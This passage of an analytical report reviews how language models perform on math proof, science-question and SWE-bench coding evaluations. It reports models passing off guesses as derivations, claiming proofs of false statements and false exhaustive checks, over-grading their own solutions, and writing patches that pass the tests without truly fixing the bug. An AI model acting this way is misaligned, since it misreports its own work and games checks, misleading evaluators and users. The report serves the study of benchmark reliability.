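| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

Grok 4 was 7 points behind the gold-medal model on short answers but 47 points behind on advanced proofs. Part of each model's drop from short answers to advanced proofs comes from harder problems, since the advanced set imitates complete IMO papers while the short-answer set includes many easier questions. But difficulty alone does not explain why models with similar short-answer scores differ so much on the same proofs.

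The advanced set also shows how well gold-medal performance carries over to new problems. Eighteen of its 30 problems were new, and six came from the 2025 USAMO. Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses more computation, scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems and 11.1% on the new ones, though it received zero on three of the new ones because it returned nothing. Huang and Yang's workflow scored 52.4% and 17.5%. Google's gold-medal model scored 69.0% and 61.1%, so its ability seems to depend much less on published problems. However, its developers wrote the benchmark and used it to guide their work, so independent results are stronger evidence.

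### The contests of 2025–2026

The best independent evidence comes from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT that keeps testing models on recent contests and also produced *Proof or Bluff?*. The group ran the leading systems of the time on the December 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and submitted their proofs to the official jury, which knew that language models had written them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, using software that had it refine its proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

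The next table gives results from the USAMO of March 2026, again in percentages. The first column is the average score on contests that ask only for an answer. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the testers altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked the models to prove them. A model succeeds if it points out the error or admits that it has no proof.

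| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |

GPT-5.5 lost less than one point out of 42 on average. The gap between answers and proofs on olympiad problems has therefore nearly closed for the strongest models, but it remains wide for others. Claude Opus 4.6 is only 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers, but its proofs earned about half as many points as GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.4 on answers but trails it by 21 points on proofs. A good score on questions with numerical answers is still a poor guide to how well a model can write proofs.

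This conclusion rests on few problems. The MathArena team cautions that contests of this size can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models. GPT-5.5 also came out in April, a month after the contest, so its training data might have included the problems. That doubt doesn't apply to the Putnam result, because the team submitted the proofs during the competition.

High proof scores also don't show that a model constructs a proof whenever it answers a question. A model that can prove a result may still guess when a test asks only for a number. An August 2026 audit by Ren and colleagues found such shortcuts on science questions. The working behind a finished proof may also be faulty. Researchers have found illogical steps in models' reasoning on Putnam problems.

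Everything a contest asks students to prove is true, so a model that always claims to have a proof is never wrong about whether the statement is true. GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% on the USAMO, yet it claimed to have proved about 62% of the false statements. These came from research mathematics, which is harder to check than olympiad problems. Even so, until someone has checked the proof, GPT-5.4's claim to have proved a statement is weak evidence that the statement is true.

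### How well graders agree

Checking proofs takes experts a long time, so researchers would like language models to do it. In early 2025, models did it badly. When Mahdavi and colleagues showed models a correct solution and a flawed one, the models identified the correct one 46–57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the 2025 USAMO, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while Petrov and colleagues had given them 0.9 in *Proof or Bluff?*.

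Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, published a more demanding test in October 2026. They took correct solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and planted errors in them, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, to produce 48 solutions that deserved various grades. Two experts then graded each one. The team measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is

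1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

where a difference of d points counts as d². Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. A difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one.

The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time, so even expert grades are somewhat uncertain. All the models tested stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. On average, Kimi K2.5 gave about 2 points too many and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few.

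The researchers also had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge its own arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models in this comparison, stayed at 0.66.

These figures seem to conflict with *Beyond Benchmarks*, which describes automated grading as accurate. For the 2026 USAMO, a jury of three models graded the solutions before people reviewed them, and the jury's total was within 0.6 percentage points of the final score for each of the three contestants with published comparisons. But the reviewers started from the jury's grades, which may have influenced them. Individual judges also made larger errors that don't show in the jury's totals. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with a final score of 74.4%, and Claude Opus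 4.6 gave its own 58.9%, compared with 47.0%.

Grading accuracy also depends on the kind of solution. In *REFGRADER*, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised nearly complete proofs fairly well but gave too many points to weak and partial ones. Ospanov and colleagues deliberately produced many partly correct solutions, which are the hardest to grade. Average scores can also make a grader look more accurate than it is on individual solutions. Luong and colleagues found that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.93 or more with those of human experts. But when models had to sort single solutions into four grades without a reference solution, the most accurate, o3, was right only 54.0% of the time. An automatic grader may therefore be good enough to compare models but too unreliable to certify a particular proof.

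Grading errors of this size would not overturn the main result for GPT-5.5. Even if the graders had given it one point too many on every problem, its true score on the 2026 USAMO would still be about 84%, nearly three times the previous year's best result. Such errors matter more for mid-ranked models, whose solutions earn partial credit.

A proof needs no human or automatic grader if the model writes it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This is much harder than writing a proof for people. GPT-5.5 wrote Lean proofs for only 17.1% of 41 statements from recent research papers, though many of these would need thousands of lines of code.

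## Guessing and searching on expert-level science questions

Olympiad graders read the whole proof, so a lucky answer earns few points. Most tests of expert-level science have no such graders and ask for answers that a computer can check. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions by specialists in dozens of subjects. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), each question has a clear answer that is easy to verify but hard to find quickly online. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 24% of the text-only questions are multiple choice and the rest need a short exact answer.

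In August 2026, Ren and colleagues at Alibaba published an audit of how models reach such answers. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, some from HLE and some from contest-level sets. The prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention shortcuts. Other language models then judged each solution for solution hacking.

### What counts as a hack

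Ren and colleagues call a correct solution a hack if it meets three conditions. The shortcut must replace a step that the question is meant to test, so guessing an incidental number on the way doesn't count. It must bypass the ability being tested, which a valid alternative method does not do. And the reasoning must fail to establish the answer, for example because it shows only that a guess fits some of the clues.

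One chemistry question asked for the identity of a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it matched this figure, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or nitrate (77%), and thallium nitrite, at 81.6%, is closer to 81% than either. In a similar question about another metal, the model first reduced the data to an equation with one unknown, the metal's atomic mass. Then it tried iron, checked every condition, and used the equation to rule out the other candidates. Both solutions tested candidates, but Ren and colleagues count only the thallium one as a hack.

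A physics question asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The derivation is short. The pull in such a rope is proportional to the stretch, and the horizontal pull is the same everywhere, so pieces of equal mass are equally spaced horizontally. The vertical pull grows by the same amount from each piece to the next, so the height depends on the square of the horizontal distance, which makes the shape a parabola. The model got stuck on the forces, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added two lines of justification.

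The paper's main mathematical example is less convincing. The task was to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this shows only that the candidate matches the product, but a match proves the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The question's author may have wanted another technique, but since the search does establish the answer, it arguably isn't a hack under the third condition.

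This defence assumes that the model really tested the numbers for primality. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. The expert who read the solution found the error by doing the arithmetic, but an automated judge accepted the claim.

Long calculations are crude in a different way. One AIME problem from 2025 rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the two curves meet in the lower right quadrant. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, describes how models solve it. They combine the equation of the rotated curve with the original and solve the resulting equation of degree four. A clever student notices that the rotated curve is also the mirror image of the original in the line y = −√3x. The curves therefore meet on that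 line, where x² + √3x − 4 = 0 and x is about 1.31. The long calculation shows less insight, but it is a valid derivation.

The test's rules on running code also affect what a correct answer shows. In another AIME problem, students must count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. Students have to solve it by hand, but a simple program can check all 387 million triples, so Epoch AI advises ignoring AIME scores that models earn with Python.

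### More recall than search

Ren and colleagues sort the shortcuts into five kinds, plus a category for the rest. The table shows the percentage of flagged solutions in each subject that fall into each category.

| Shortcut | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated trial | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
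| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a likely answer and checks that it fits | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

Searching for an answer and extending a pattern together make up a quarter of the shortcuts in mathematics and at most 7% in the other subjects. A search needs a target that is easy to check, and questions in physics and chemistry rarely provide one. Most shortcuts in those two subjects consist of recalling a formula or a compound and checking that it fits. The exact percentages are uncertain, because an early version of the judge and a human expert agreed on the kind of shortcut in only 48% of the solutions they both flagged.

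A pattern can fit many cases and still leave the answer uncertain. One model listed the first terms of a sequence, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, and noted that the tenth is 16. It guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio, 1.618…, rounded down. Multiplying by 1.6 instead gives the same first twelve terms, so the first ten can't show which constant is right. The two rules first differ at the thirteenth term, which is 21 with the golden ratio and 20 with 1.6.

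### Experts and judge models

To measure how well a model can detect hacks, the team had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An early automated judge had flagged 107 of these and cleared 193. Each solution went to one expert, who did not know the judge's verdict. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions overall, with rates of 45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry. These figures don't show how common hacks are in general, because the team deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

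The final judge is a panel of the same three models, deciding by majority vote. No model judges its own solutions, so when one of the three wrote a solution, the other two must both agree to flag it. The judges see the question and the solution but not the reference answer. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, whereas a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on 64.8%. The panel caught 63 of the 103 hacks the experts found and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions.

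### How often the panel flagged solutions

Ren and colleagues propose a score that counts only correct answers without a flag, which they call derivation-adjusted accuracy:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − flagged share of correct answers).

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 48.1% × 0.790, or 38.0%. The table gives the results for all eleven models as percentages. Only solutions with correct answers can count as hacks, but the second column counts shortcuts in all solutions, right or wrong.

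| Model | Correct | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
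| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models' scores are more inflated, which is true as a proportion of correct answers. The panel flagged 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers. But GPT-4.1 had few correct answers, so the adjustment lowers its score by only 4.4 points, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5 and 10.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only about 7% of the GPT-4.1 solutions flagged for shortcuts had the right answer.

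The adjustment also moves Kimi K3 to first place in the ranking and Gemini 3.1 Pro from fifth to second. Gemini's rise is doubtful because Gemini is on the panel. The panel flags Gemini's solutions only if both remaining judges agree, while two votes out of three are enough to flag a solution from Kimi K3 or GPT-5.5. In a separate sample of 300 solutions, a majority of three judges flagged 29.5% and all three flagged 22.0%, so the stricter requirement could account for several points.

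### Difficulty, subject and model version

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for HLE questions. The paper says the last two rates cover eleven models, but they seem to come mainly from the six that the team tested first. Those six average 33.2%, which the paper gives as its overall rate, while all eleven in the table average 28.6%. The rates were 16.1% for contest problems and 26.3% for HLE questions when the team included only the strongest version from each model family.

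The rise also differs by subject:

| Subject | Textbook | Contest | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |

Difficulty isn't the only cause. Among the contest and HLE sets, PHYBench had the lowest rate, 16%, even though its physics problems are hard. This may be because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than a whole number or the name of a compound. Ren and colleagues also suspect that models learn to guess because their training rewards them for matching the final answer, but they did not test this.

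A comparison of successive model versions used 289 questions and a single judge from outside each family. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 43.2% in 4.6 and 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8, which was also less accurate than 4.7.

In the main results, this reversal mostly concerns wrong answers. The panel flagged 21.2% of correct answers by Opus 4.7 and 23.7% of those by Opus 4.8, a difference that the stricter voting rule for Opus 4.7 could explain. The flagged share of wrong answers, calculated from the table, rose from about 21% to 46%. Opus 4.8 apparently took shortcuts more often on questions it got wrong, but its correct answers were almost as trustworthy as Opus 4.7's.

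### Are the rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, because in the expert sample the panel missed 40 hacks and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. But whether misses outnumber false alarms depends on how common hacks are. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that the panel catches 61.2% of hacks and wrongly flags 16.8% of clean solutions everywhere, as it did in the expert sample. If the true share of hacks is t, it flags the share

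F = 0.612t + 0.168(1 − t).

The flagged rate F is higher than the true rate t whenever t is below 0.168/(0.168 + 0.388), or about 30%. For example, if 200 of 1,000 solutions are hacks, the panel catches 122 of them but also flags 135 clean solutions, for a total of 257. Solving the equation for t gives a true rate of about 12% for GPT-5.5, compared with 22.0% in the table, and about 46% for HLE questions, compared with the reported 37.4%.

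These corrected figures are unreliable because the panel's error rates clearly vary. If it wrongly flagged 16.8% of clean solutions everywhere, it could not have flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions or 12.3% of Kimi K3's, so false alarms must be rarer in those two sets. The expert sample probably exaggerates the false alarm rate because it contains unusually many clean solutions that had already looked suspicious to the first judge. It may also exaggerate the panel's ability to catch hacks, because it contains unusually many obvious ones.

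The team's correction for the first judge avoids this problem. Experts confirmed hacks in 62.6% of the solutions this judge had flagged and found them in 20.7% of those it had cleared. These two percentages do not depend on how many flagged and cleared solutions the team sampled. If the judge flags 20% of solutions in ordinary use, the true share of hacks is about 0.626 × 20% + 0.207 × 80%, or 29%. Ren and colleagues calculated this separately for each model and subject. Their estimates rose from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

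This is good evidence that the first judge undercounted hacks by the three models whose solutions the experts read. But the published rates come from the panel, and the experts labelled no solutions by the other eight models and none to the textbook problems. Applying the same correction to the textbook problems would imply that about 22% of solutions are hacks, which is hard to believe when 89% of the answers are right. The lower-bound claim is therefore plausible for three models and unproven for the rest. Adjusted accuracy is also uncertain because it depends only on the panel's error rates for correct answers, which the paper doesn't report separately.

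### Forbidding shortcuts

If models guess only when they can't do better, forbidding guesses should leave them without an answer. Ren and colleagues tested this with four prompts on the three panel models. The ban-list prompt forbids each kind of shortcut. Under the necessity prompt, a solution earns credit only if its reasoning proves that no other answer is possible. The guardrail prompt explains the grading but allows an exhaustive search where that is the intended method. The pre-commit prompt makes the model name its method before it starts and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four tell the model to write "CANNOT SOLVE RIGOROUSLY" if it can't complete a derivation. The table gives percentages of 1,008 solutions.

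| Prompt | Abstained | Flagged | Correct | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 22.3 | 41.5 | 34.7 |
| Guardrail | 13.1 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 35.1 |
| Ban-list | 13.2 | 10.5 | 38.3 | 34.8 |
| Necessity | 16.5 | 9.6 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Pre-commit | 22.5 | 6.9 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Under the pre-commit prompt, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Adjusted accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models abstained on 22.5% of the questions. Ren and colleagues argue that adjusted accuracy would have risen if the models could have derived the answers they guessed, and conclude that most of the lost score had never reflected real ability.

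However, every prompt both forbade shortcuts and invited the model to give up. The results suggest that models sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved with more effort. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost under the pre-commit prompt, 4.8 came from flagged answers and 3.4 from answers that had counted as properly derived. Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for most of those 3.4 points. Its adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one point or less.

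The team would have needed one prompt that only forbids shortcuts and another that only lets the model decline to answer to separate the two effects. It avoided the first because a model that has to answer might hide its shortcut. That worry is reasonable, but without separate tests, the cause of the lower score remains uncertain.

The results with the guardrail prompt support the team's reading better. Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points although the models abstained on 13.1% of the questions, so most of these abstentions probably replaced wrong answers. Adjusted accuracy hardly changed. On contest problems, though, forbidding shortcuts sometimes raised adjusted accuracy. In mathematics it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% with the necessity prompt, and in chemistry from 52.4% to 64.3% with the guardrail prompt, though the chemistry gain is only five more solutions out of 42. Models evidently guess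 some answers that they could have derived, so a flagged solution doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

### False steps and wrong reference answers

A model can also reach a correct answer through a derivation that contains a mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from HLE. They left out multiple-choice questions and questions that needed only recall. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

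This number depends on difficult judgements. Physicists read 174 of the solutions and, separately, two language models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and his decisions determined 16 of the 24 cases. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on where the first one was. Ren and colleagues had one expert per solution, so a second expert might have sided with their panel on some of its apparent misses.

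False steps and hacks are different faults. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model didn't justify it, so the remembered parabola would pass their check. Conversely, a derivation with two slips that cancel out contains false steps but no shortcut. When Ren and colleagues ran a step-checking program on 226 correct solutions, it passed 14.7% of the hacked ones and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones. Checking for only one of these faults therefore misses some correct answers that lack a sound argument.

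Yeadon and colleagues also found that the models they tested as judges relied heavily on whether a solution's final answer matched the reference answer, which is a good reason to hide the reference answer from judges. Eight models looked for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Seeing it helped them catch 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions whose final answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when the final answer was right. When the team presented a solution's own wrong answer to seven of the models as the correct one, flagging fell by 66 points.

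Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Ren and colleagues put the share of defective items in their sample at about 3%, but that sample also included contest problems and other subjects. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists further defects, such as questions that lack a necessary condition and answers that contradict the accompanying solution. If the reference answer is wrong, a sound derivation earns no credit, and a model can score only by making a matching mistake or having seen the reference answer before.

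### Answers too large to guess

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems up to research level, is meant to make guessing useless. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a solver who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of being right. Reviewers also look for patterns and shortcuts that would let a solver avoid the work. With s = 0.01 in the earlier formula, one correct answer would raise the probability that a model has the ability from 0.5 to 0.99.

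That 1% applies only to guessing the final answer, but a model can instead guess a step towards it. Suppose a question asks how many regions a circle is divided into when chords join 1,000 points on it. The answer is 41,417,624,251, which nobody would guess. But a student could assume, without justification, that the formula is a polynomial of degree four. The counts for one to five points (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) then determine the polynomial, which gives the right answer. Her answer is strong evidence that she found the correct formula, but it is no evidence that she can prove it.

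Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did something similar on a variant of a public FrontierMath sample problem, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Sometimes it recalled the formula it needed but named the wrong source. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. FrontierMath's private problems are designed to resist this technique, and most are harder than the sample, but the model was good at it.

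When the answer is a small number, a model can reach it even with a strategy that fails. In one 2024 IMO problem, a snail must cross a board with hidden monsters, and the solver has to find how many attempts it needs in the worst case. The surprising answer is 3. Deep Think gave this answer in four of ten tries, each time with a completely wrong argument. Grok 4 reached it several times with a strategy that fails if two monsters are diagonally adjacent. The answer might have been in both models' training data.

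### Mathematicians read the solutions

Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 complete chains of thought that OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote on FrontierMath problems. Thirteen led to a correct answer. In a substantial minority of those, the mathematicians found what Epoch AI calls "cheesing", where the model essentially guesses instead of working through all the intended reasoning. In one case, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. More often than not, the model solved the problem without cheesing. The sample is small, and OpenAI supplied the chains of thought from its own test runs.

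The mathematicians agreed that o3-mini-high was extremely knowledgeable, and they rated its use of relevant theorems at least 3 out of 5 on about two thirds of the problems, so its successes don't look like luck. One called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that finds easy experiments to get started. Working mathematicians also use such experiments, but they then try to prove what they have found.

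Wide knowledge can provide a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, according to a preliminary analysis, the model found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Citing an established theorem is legitimate under Ren and colleagues' rules, and a researcher would be glad to find one. Still, the answer is weaker evidence that the model could have solved the problem without the preprint.

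FrontierMath has also had faulty answers. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Problem writers apparently have trouble getting answers right when the answers are hard to guess.

Using problems with hard-to-guess answers can also hide what a model can do. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki analysed eleven attempts at a Tier 4 problem of his, which asks for a large whole number and takes seven steps, each needing a different insight. Only one attempt gave the correct number. Together, the eleven attempts covered most of the solution, but because only the final answer was scored, the other ten received zero, the same score as an attempt that made no progress.

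## Code that passes the tests

A programming task can have many correct solutions, whereas a science question usually has one reference answer, so programming benchmarks run the model's code and check what it does. The best known, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers had already dealt with. The model gets the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and must write a patch, a change to the code.

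According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench task has two sets of tests, which the model does not see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code but should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, so they catch patches that break something else. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test in both sets. Researchers mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks so that it could remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

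### A narrow fix and a repair

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and a user complains that it shows 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. In fact, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Here are the program's condition for a leap year and two possible patches. In Python, % gives the remainder of a division and != means "is not equal to".

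```
Old code:    year % 4 == 0
Narrow fix:  year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
Repair:      year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The developers add a test for 1900 and keep their old tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. Both patches pass all four, but the narrow fix still treats 2100 as a leap year. A third patch that excluded every year divisible by 100 would fail the test for 2000, which was a leap year.

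The narrow fix is correct for every year from 1900 to 2099, so it would do no harm in a program that only handles the birthdays of living people. But passing the four tests is weak evidence that its author knows the leap-year rule. A narrow fix is at least offered as a solution, whereas tampering with the tests, such as by deleting them, leaves the bug in place.

A model that can't see the tests can still write a patch that handles only the example in the issue, and the patch will pass if the tests check little else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a similar case from SymPy, a program for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates, because the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned something that SymPy treated as true whatever the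 number was. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part was zero. A tool called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate.

### Testing the patches again

This problem is older than language models. Early repair programs such as GenProg generated variants of a faulty program and used tests to guide the search, much as the grid-puzzle programs used the example grids. In their review *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the software is supposed to do. For two of the early repair programs, plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Patches written by human beginners can also fit the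 tests too closely.

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three of the best tools of the time. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. The team first ran the projects' other test files too, and 7.8% of the patches failed. This alone lowered CodeStory's score from 62.2% to 57.0%.

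They then had GPT-4o mini write new tests designed to pass with either the developers' patch or the tool's, but not both. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the tool's patches. A difference need not be an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures. The tool's patch made saving possible but discarded one component of the figure. The developers' patch kept that component available after loading, but the issue did not specify whether this was required.

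Wang and colleagues estimate from the 22 clear errors and the failures on the developers' tests that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract, 6.4 in its main text). If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true figure depends largely on what a patch is expected to do when the issue is vague.

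Few of the clear errors resemble the narrow fix for 1900. Of the 22 patches, 6 solved only part of the problem and 11 solved it but broke something else. The team put the SymPy patch in the second group. Three others made unnecessary changes and two contained plain mistakes. In the whole sample of 77, 21 patches behaved differently because the tool had added something, and only 4 because it had left something out.

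### Newer agents

An agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and revise its work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents in the SWE-bench Verified ranking at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to write tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed. They also had it write deliberately faulty patches that still passed, then add tests to catch them.

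The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, saw its score fall from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped from first place to fifth. An earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of faults found depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which may be too strong. In one Django task, the issue asked the developers to change how a database password is passed to another program. The new test uses a password that is not a text string, such as a whole number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. This is a real defect if anyone configures Django with such a password, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention that case. The team also read 100 rejected patches and attributed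 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. However, they had no category for undecided cases, which made up two thirds of the sample that Wang and colleagues inspected.

Strengthened tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their own tests required details of the developers' solution, and they corrected those tests. Even with those tasks excluded, the strengthened tests rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of those that had passed in 2025. The study does not cover models released in 2026.

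### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, care about more than what the code does, because someone will have to read and modify it later. The exception for 1900 might bother them even in a program that never has to handle the year 2100.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, first compared tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. Only one of the passing submissions had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a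 passing submission, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task. They found no patch that treated the tested cases specially. METR excluded several attempts in which the model had found the developers' solution online.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without telling them who or what had written each patch. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review, and merging it means accepting it into the project.) The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of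 the passing patches were not good enough to merge.

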